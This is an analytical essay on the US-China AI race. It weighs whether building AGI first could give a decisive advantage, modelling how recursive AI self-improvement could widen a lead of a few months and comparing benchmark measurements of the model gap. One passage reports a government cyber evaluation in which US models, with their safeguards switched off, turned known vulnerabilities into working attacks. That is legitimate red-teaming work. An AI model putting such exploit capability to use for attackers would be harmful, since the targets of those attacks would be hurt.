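# Can the US-China race to AGI have a clear winner, or will the US lead in AI software and China in robots?

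## What the race is, and what would count as winning it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and American officials and executives often describe them as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. On this view, whichever country builds AGI first will dominate the other economically and militarily for a long time. A competing forecast is that neither country will win outright, because American companies will keep the lead in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) while China pulls ahead in robots and other machines that use AI. We call this outcome divided leadership.

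Which forecast looks better depends a good deal on the definition of winning, and Americans who want to win have defined it in several ways.

### How a competition became a race

Talk of an AI race is older than the worry about AGI. In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describe as a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. ChatGPT came out the following month, and after that key members of the administration grew increasingly concerned about AGI in particular, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

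Until 2024, "the AI race" could mean just another economic competition, according to Mateusz, who analysed the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis. Two widely read essays that year raised the stakes to include military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies.

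In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The proposal appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the AI supply chain a top-priority rating. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

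The rest of the chapter doesn't fit this recommendation well. The commissioners judged the two countries "neck-and-neck", with the leader varying by technology, and they gave China a clear advantage in manufacturing-intensive fields such as batteries and electric cars. They also asked Congress to consider restricting or banning imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. The document that did most to make the sprint to AGI official therefore already contained evidence for the forecast of divided leadership.

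In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". Trump's foreword calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House's summary of the plan describes the prize a little differently, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. That is a contest for customers and influence, which a country could lose even if it had the most capable AI.

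### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

The race has no agreed finish line because people define AGI differently. The USCC defined it as AI that matches or beats humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what most writers call superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets a much lower standard of human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The usual Silicon Valley meaning falls somewhere in between, as described by Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a recorded conversation, he described AGI as AI as smart as the smartest humans across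 a wide range of tasks, and admitted that people have not agreed on the terms.

A country could therefore win the race by Stokes's definition and still be far from winning it by the commission's. The choice of definition also affects what people think a government should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. How much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

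Advocates of racing want AGI for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A rivalry between two states requires only a weaker version, a lead large enough for one state to impose its terms on the other. The usual reason for expecting AI to bring such a lead is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and so accelerates progress.

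Mateusz points out that the case for racing depends on several further claims. It must be possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive advantage. The United States getting it must be good for the world, or at least for Americans. The United States must be able to build it soon enough to justify the cost. And trying to build it must still be the country's best option after China reacts. People usually argue about the last claim and take the others for granted, but someone could easily believe that such an AI is possible and doubt that any country could build it in time.

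### Three things that winning could mean

Winning the race could mean building AGI first, keeping a lasting lead over the rival country, or being able to impose terms on it. It is easy to describe cases where building AGI first would not lead to the other two, although the hope is that it would.

A lasting lead may be hard to achieve. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach about as well. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think that o1's release itself gave away the most valuable piece of information, which was that the approach worked. Knowledge also spreads through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone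 can run and adapt them, and through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If AGI followed the same pattern as o1, a Chinese company could match a US system within months of its announcement.

One precedent does not prove much, because o1 could not take over its developers' work. A system able to do that might widen the gap in those same four months. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and physical bottlenecks to slow the improvement. They also point out that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades. Both technologies depend on industrial capacity, heavy investment and manufacturing know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. If they are right about the cause,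 a lead in manufacturing should generally last longer than a lead in AI models.

A country could also stay ahead for years and still be unable to dictate anything. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was more powerful than its opponents by all measures and still, in his judgement, failed to get the outcome it fought for. Iraq is a debatable example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. If the United States built AGI first and kept its lead for a decade, China's government could keep refusing American demands for as long as it could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. China is also a far stronger opponent than the United States faced in any of those three wars.

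The comparison is limited because in those wars Washington was trying to decide who would govern a foreign country, which takes years of occupation and a good deal of local consent. Getting China to accept inspectors in its data centres, for example, is a smaller demand and might require a smaller advantage. "Imposing terms" can therefore mean demands of very different sizes, and anyone who predicts a decisive victory should specify which terms they mean.

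The pursuit of such a decisive advantage strains strategic stability, even if neither country achieves it. Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither rival gains by striking first in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, because a leader who expects retaliation has little to gain from striking first. Arms-race stability means that neither side expects a build-up to bring an advantage worth having. Arbel and Tokson argue that a government which saw its rival on the verge of neutralising its defences might prefer to strike at once with the weapons it had. That would be a preventive attack, made now because the rival is expected to be too strong later. Long before that point, each country's investment in AI can look like a threat to the other, which invests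 more in reply, and both end up less secure.

### Which hardware China leads in

Commentators who divide the field into American software and Chinese hardware mean physical hardware, which covers robots, drones, vehicles, factory machines and their parts. China trails in computing hardware, which covers AI chips and the data centres that hold them. In Chivvis and Kahl's conversation, Kahl estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power was either in the United States or held by American companies, against about 15 per cent for China. Chinese chipmakers also cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. This makes the machines a chokepoint, meaning a supply that one side controls and the other cannot soon replace.

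China leads in much physical hardware. It installed roughly 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed about 35,000. People mean this kind of hardware when they speak of Chinese hardware leadership. It is easy to confuse with computing hardware because every capable robot contains both, a chip to run its model and motors to move its limbs.

### The forecast of divided leadership

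The best-known argument that the race has more than one track is *The Real AI Race*, which Kahl and Jim Mitre published in Foreign Affairs in July 2025. Their summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguishes five races. One is the race to innovate, the familiar sprint to AGI. In three others, the two countries compete to bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to work it into their economies while managing the disruption, and to supply the chips, data centres, models and standards that the rest of the world uses. The fifth, which they should stay out of, is a race to the bottom in which both sides cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre gave the United States a narrow lead in innovation but thought its position in the other four was far more precarious. In their view, it could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider contest.

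In November 2025, Kahl told Chivvis that "we could see a future" in which America leads at the frontier and sells AI as a service to the world, while China dominates in turning AI into industrial capacity. By January 2026, he was more confident, writing in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that the most plausible outcome may be "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

He starts by observing that an edge in one part of AI does not automatically carry over to another. America's strength comes mainly from computing hardware, which lets its companies train larger models and bear the cost of running them for millions of customers. Chinese companies cannot easily match that, but their models are cheaper and already nearly as good for drafting text, writing routine code or answering customers. A country that wants to spread AI through its factories and sell it abroad needs a good-enough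 model at a low price.

China also has the factories. In Chivvis and Kahl's conversation, he put Chinese industrial capacity at more than that of "the free world put together", and pointed to "dark factories" where the lights stay off because almost nobody works there. He added that Beijing is more comfortable than Washington with machines replacing workers, because China's population is ageing and shrinking. He thinks the result would be an exaggerated version of the present, in which the United States dominates global services such as finance and China dominates production.

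One of Kahl's reasons has held up less well. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the second most powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia. Kahl thought this made a divided outcome more likely, because it would help Chinese companies spread their cheaper technology and put AI into machines. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Beijing then limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. The forecast still holds, since the factories and the demography do not depend on Nvidia.

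Kahl's forecast is more vulnerable in its starting assumption, that a lead in one part of AI doesn't carry over to another. This is a fair description of AI when Kahl wrote, but AGI might change it. A country with AGI could use it to design robots and run the factories that make them. If those robots then built more robots and factories, production would grow faster and faster, which some writers call an industrial explosion, and the country leading in models might overtake the one leading in robots. Kahl's forecast assumes that this won't happen, or will happen slowly enough for China to keep its advantage.

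### Whether China is racing to AGI at all

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not racing to AGI. According to his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that speeds up many sectors at once. The 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative are about putting AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. The latest five-year plan and a new $138 billion state venture fund both prioritize embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine. China's "Manhattan Project-like program", as Chan calls it, is for semiconductors.

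Other evidence about the leadership supports the same conclusion. Xi Jinping called for the deep integration of AI with industry, coordinated computing infrastructure and more data sharing, in remarks translated by AEI, an American think tank. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) concludes that China's government expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that operate on their own in the physical world. Even official papers with AGI in the title are weak evidence of a race. In an essay reposted by Personal Learnings, Chan examined measures that the city of Beijing issued to promote AGI and found the Chinese terms for AI and AGI almost interchangeable. The measures offered ordinary support for computing, data, models and applications, with no hint of a radical transformation of society.

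Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, speak openly of AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* warns Western readers against treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese lab with that aim. CSET attributes this aim to the state as well. Its researchers had experts assess the Chinese scientific literature and concluded that China's public claim to be working toward AGI is true.

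These findings conflict less than they seem to. Countries can work toward AGI without believing that the first to build it will rule the other, and there is a race only if they believe this. The American case that China does is weak. Mateusz relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the USCC cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Stokes, whose CNAS study is the most recent of these, considered four interpretations of China's approach and thinks it is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. In his account, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but the Chinese AI community is not guided by it the way Silicon Valley is, and might never be.

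A government's present priorities are a poor guide to what it would do with AGI if one of its companies built it. Some of the Chinese interest in robots is also part of the pursuit of AGI. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, describes an AI model as a brain that gets hands and feet, acts on the world and improves by learning from the results. According to CSET, many senior Chinese scientists doubt that large generative models alone will lead to general intelligence. If they are right, a country that leads in robots may be closer to AGI than one would guess from its language models.

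## How a lead of a few months could become decisive

A Chinese company might match an American AGI within months, as DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1. But if the AGI could take over AI research, the country that had it first would use it to build a better system, then use that system to build an even better one, while its rival kept working at human speed. By the time the rival had AGI, the leader would have something far more capable.

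A lead of a few months could become decisive only if AI speeds up research a lot and the follower can't catch up in the meantime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing, but accepts that superintelligence could arise very quickly through such a speedup.

### The loop, step by step

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

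The modern version starts with less capable machines. Researchers at an AI company look for better algorithms and test them on the company's chips. When AI systems take over some of this work, the company gets more research done. Some of that research raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability the company gets from a given amount of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With more efficient software, the same chips can run a more capable model or more copies of the old one, so the company starts the next round of research with a stronger AI workforce.

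None of this requires new chips, so it could happen quickly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares how long different improvements take. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, however. Each discovery makes the AI a better researcher, but it may also leave harder problems behind, and then progress can slow down even though machines do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or computing. (They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which is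 much narrower than the usual meaning.)

### A model with a fixed number of chips

A simple model shows how this affects a race. Let R be all the research a country has done so far, and S the quality of its software. Suppose S = R^r, and AI does all the research at a rate equal to S. Then dR/dt = R^r.

The exponent r measures how much better the software gets when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1, software quality doubles too, and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, quality rises by about 40 per cent and the growth rate falls over time. If r is 2, quality quadruples, so every doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equation quality reaches infinity on a definite date.

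An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff helps explain that last case. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years. Ord, who retells the example, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something that the model leaves out must take over by the four-year mark.

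Suppose that two countries have the same number of chips and follow the same path, but one is six months behind. If growth is exponential and software quality doubles every four months, the leader's software stays 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as good as the follower's however long the race goes on.

With r = 2, the solution is S = 1/(T − t)², where T is the date on which S becomes infinite. Twelve months before the leader reaches its own T, it is ahead by a factor of (18/12)², or 2.25. The factor is 9 three months before that date and 49 one month before. Since both countries have the same chips, the leader's AI is by then doing 49 times as much research per month as the follower's. We chose r = 2 to illustrate the effect, and it is at the high end of what the evidence supports.

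The follower still reaches each level of software six months after the leader, including the ceiling, if there is one. The loop makes the leader's advantage much bigger but doesn't make it last longer. To win, the leader would have to use those six months to do something the follower could not undo.

With unequal chips, the leader does better. Kahl estimated that the United States has about five times as much high-end AI computing power as China. If research speed were proportional to chips, the follower's software would double every twenty months while the leader's doubled every four. Even with plain exponential growth, a lead of 2.8 times would grow to about 15 times within a year, and the follower's lag in months would grow too. Strict proportionality exaggerates this, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes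 effect. Still, a follower with far fewer chips would find it hard to match the leader's pace of progress, even with a delay.

A lead could also become large without accelerating growth. Ord considers a case where automated research runs ten times as fast as human research, so the leader makes a decade of progress each year at the human pace. A rival that automated its research six months later would be five years behind by that measure. He concludes that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could become large differences in power.

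### How large r is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, which corresponds to r here, by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. In the data they use, algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. Research effort did too, since the leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips both grew at about that rate. That gives an r of about 1, which is the threshold.

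The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers disagree widely about that. Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimates a tenfold improvement a year when every part of making a model is counted, which would make r about 2.1 if research effort still tripled. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found only a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for the biggest models, which would make r about 0.8. A six-month lead could grow as it does in our example if r is 2.1, but if r is 0.8, growth would gradually slow down even if AI did all the research.

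More direct attempts to measure r are just as uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it, and they warn that their measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Ord gives no estimate and defines r differently, as the power to which AI capability is raised, so our r = 2 corresponds to 1.5 in his equations. The threshold is 1 in both.

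### What could slow the loop

The simple model, in which twice as good software means twice as much research, leaves out the chips that AI researchers need for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing on final training runs in 2024, and the rest on experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting. How serious this would be depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure that, but their results were inconclusive. Better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need, which would relieve some of the shortage.

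A second problem with a fixed supply of chips is that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large training runs. In an extreme version of their finding, an AI that discovered much better algorithms would gain little from them until someone built more data centres. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit larger training runs because companies kept giving them more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

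The slowest part of the work can also hold back the rest. If writing code takes half of a developer's time and checking it takes the other half, an AI that writes code instantly only makes the developer twice as fast. At Anthropic, the company's AI, Claude, now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect growth spurts, because AI may rapidly improve the parts of model training where success is easy to check and then stall until it can improve the others. Some of the easy parts also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at half its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

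Research also has diminishing returns. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. An exponent r partly accounts for this, but it implies that returns diminish at the same rate forever, which is unlikely.

Ord adds a limit that most earlier models left out. AI improves its successor in steps, and each step takes some time, which he calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely, because training each new model and testing whether it works will still take time. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replace people, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally plateau.

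This rules out the infinity in our model, but a large advantage is still possible. If the steady exponential had a doubling time of one month, a leader six months ahead would have software 64 times as good as the follower's. Whether a lead becomes decisive therefore depends mainly on how short the doubling time gets before the plateau, which nobody knows.

Even a very fast loop might produce the wrong kind of AI for a government that wants to dominate another. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow capabilities, such as software and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. Progress in messier work could remain slow. The leading country might have an AI that is superb at optimising algorithms but only moderately better at advising on strategy or weapons. However, a narrow system might discover methods that let AI learn efficiently in unfamiliar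 settings, and the advantage would then spread to other kinds of work.

### Evidence from 2026

Benchmarks show rapid improvement in the skills that AI research requires. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, and a benchmark doesn't measure how much faster a company's research is going.

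We depend mostly on the companies for that, and Cunningham and colleagues collected their figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared human researchers with its models on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

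None of these numbers measures AI progress. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a hundredfold rise may start from very little. Anthropic's staff also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but people often misjudge their own productivity. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. In its 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

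Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether the loop can sustain itself yet. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their estimates, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point. The loop therefore has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and perhaps less, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

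We don't put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, because the threshold depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues used an r of 1. With Ho's tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which is below 9. If we replace Anthropic's fourfold figure with the top of METR's survey range, the gain is only about 4 per cent a point, which is below either threshold. Most combinations of these estimates suggest that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but someone who trusted both Ho and Anthropic's engineers could reasonably conclude that it already is.

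Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They believe that the gain per point has been rising, since newer models help researchers much more than older ones did. Ord doubts that any measurement of this kind could show whether growth will explode, because that depends on returns at capability levels that no system has reached. He still recommends watching how quickly companies get from one generation of models to the next, and suggests that governments might require them to report it.

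A loop that isn't self-sustaining can still help the leader. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips produce better AI. This slower loop already operates, and it favours the country whose companies have more customers and can buy more chips. Because it is slower, physical and political obstacles also have more time to disrupt it. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

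Forecasts of AI progress differ a good deal. In a study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI might build its successor without progress becoming three times as fast. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks energy or chip shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because it has seen no flattening so far. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the lack of flattening so far is little evidence of when it will come.

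### Whether the follower could keep up

In our example, the follower learns nothing from the leader. In reality it would learn a good deal, which might seem to defeat the argument.

Whether a lead of a few months becomes decisive depends on how the leader's advances spread. Suppose the follower copies each advance four months after the leader makes it, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. If software quality doubles every four months, the leader stays twice as good. But if each doubling of cumulative research doubles software quality twice (r = 2), progress accelerates, and the same delay leaves the leader 25 times ahead one month before it reaches its limit. The follower is still four months behind, but software now improves far more in four months. To keep the ratio down, the follower would have to copy faster and faster. The leader could also make copying harder by keeping its best systems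 for its own research, since a follower can't distil a model without access to its outputs.

Stealing the leader's model would erase the six-month lead immediately, because the thief would get the result of all the earlier research. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, so a leader with five times as much computing power might pull ahead again. But a government counting on a decisive lead should probably worry about its laboratories' security at least as much as about the value of r.

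### What a pause costs the leader

A leader may also give up its advantage voluntarily, by pausing development to make its systems safe. If the follower keeps working, each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be than the follower's with a six-month lead, and with what remains of that lead after a pause of two weeks or three months.

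| Pause | Lead that remains | Exponential, four-month doubling | r = 2, twelve months before the leader's limit | r = 2, three months before | r = 2, one month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2.8 | 2.25 | 9 | 49 |
| Two weeks | 5.5 months | 2.6 | 2.1 | 8 | 42 |
| Three months | 3 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |

A two-week pause would reduce the leader's advantage only slightly in any of these cases. Three months, which might be long enough to examine a new system properly, would cut the leader's greatest advantage by two thirds, but 16 times is still a large margin. A leader that believed in r = 2 would be better placed to accept that delay than one that expected ordinary exponential growth. Only a six-month pause would eliminate the lead.

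How much of its lead a company loses by pausing depends on what it stops. If it delays a release but keeps using its AI for internal research, it loses revenue but very little of its technical lead. If it stops training new models but continues running experiments, it loses part of the lead. It loses a full month of lead for each month of the pause only if it stops all research.

A leader may have reason to pause late. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that supporters of racing often argue that safety researchers make the most progress when they have the most capable models to study. If they are right, a month of safety work is worth more near the end of the process than at the beginning. But a leader would also find it hardest to stop near the end, because it would see its greatest advantage shrinking and might suspect that its rival was about to enter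 the same rapid phase.

A country's lead is also different from a company's. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads, according to The Next Web. Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of the best Chinese one and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stops for three months, its own lead over China falls to three months, but the competitor overtakes it and the US lead falls only to five. For the national lead to shrink by three months, every American company ahead of China would have to stop.

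Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together. If American and Chinese companies all stopped for three months, the United States would still be six months ahead when they resumed. The leader therefore gives up much less by pausing jointly than by pausing alone, as long as it can check that the follower has stopped.

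## How far ahead US models are, and why China stays close

Most measurements put the American lead at four to eight months, although some suggest there is almost none. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The following month Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). There was evidence for both views because the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test.

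### Tests on which the models are nearly level

The best-known evidence of a close race is the AI Index from Stanford University, which put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was rated 1,464.

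A percentage of such a rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent even if no votes changed. The 39-point difference is more informative, because on the usual chess scale it means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is close, but voters can only judge the differences they notice, and if both models answer an easy question correctly, they may choose based on style.

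LiveBench, which scores models on questions and puzzles, shows a similar gap. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the top Chinese models were 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). With both scores above 80 per cent, few questions are left that could separate the models. Lea warned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

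The gap between US and Chinese models is clearer on harder tests. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, ranked first on Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, the part of a website that users see. But on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, it scored about 39 per cent while some American models scored close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

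K3 was also far behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

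### The lag in months

Several groups measure the gap as a lag, the time since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In its statistical model, each AI has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the AI solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An AI succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, which puts every model on one scale.

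On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It was 460 points behind OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, whose odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of only two months. The results differ mainly because DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model did well. Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest. But on PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites programs in another programming language and is unpublished so that companies can't train their models on its questions, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

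CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips, so it might favor a particular result. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

UK AISI estimated a smaller gap for much the same models. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

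Epoch AI, which has tracked the gap longest, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Its narrower comparison of open-weight and closed models since January 2026 puts the best open-weight models four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close, rather than four.

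Estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured, because companies release models every few months and progress comes in jumps. Suppose that American models score 150 in January and 156 in June, and a Chinese model scores 153 in September. China is eight months behind compared with the January model, three months behind compared with the June model, and about five and a half months behind using a line drawn through the American scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit lines to the data, which seems right, since the other two methods depend heavily on release dates.

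A month of lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. When models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. At the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning, it would equal 3.5. So China could stay seven months behind while the capability gap more than doubled, which is how an accelerating loop of AI research would help the leader.

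### After the September releases

The gap appears to have stopped closing and may have widened, according to the newest figures. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores as of November 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of the difference may come from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. Epoch compared two slightly older models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and put the gap at six to seven months. The nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware also mentions is a projection of what tighter controls might do.

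The best estimate from these measurements is that China's public models are six to eight months behind US ones in late 2026. The lag is smaller for everyday writing and website code, and probably larger for hacking and the hardest mathematics.

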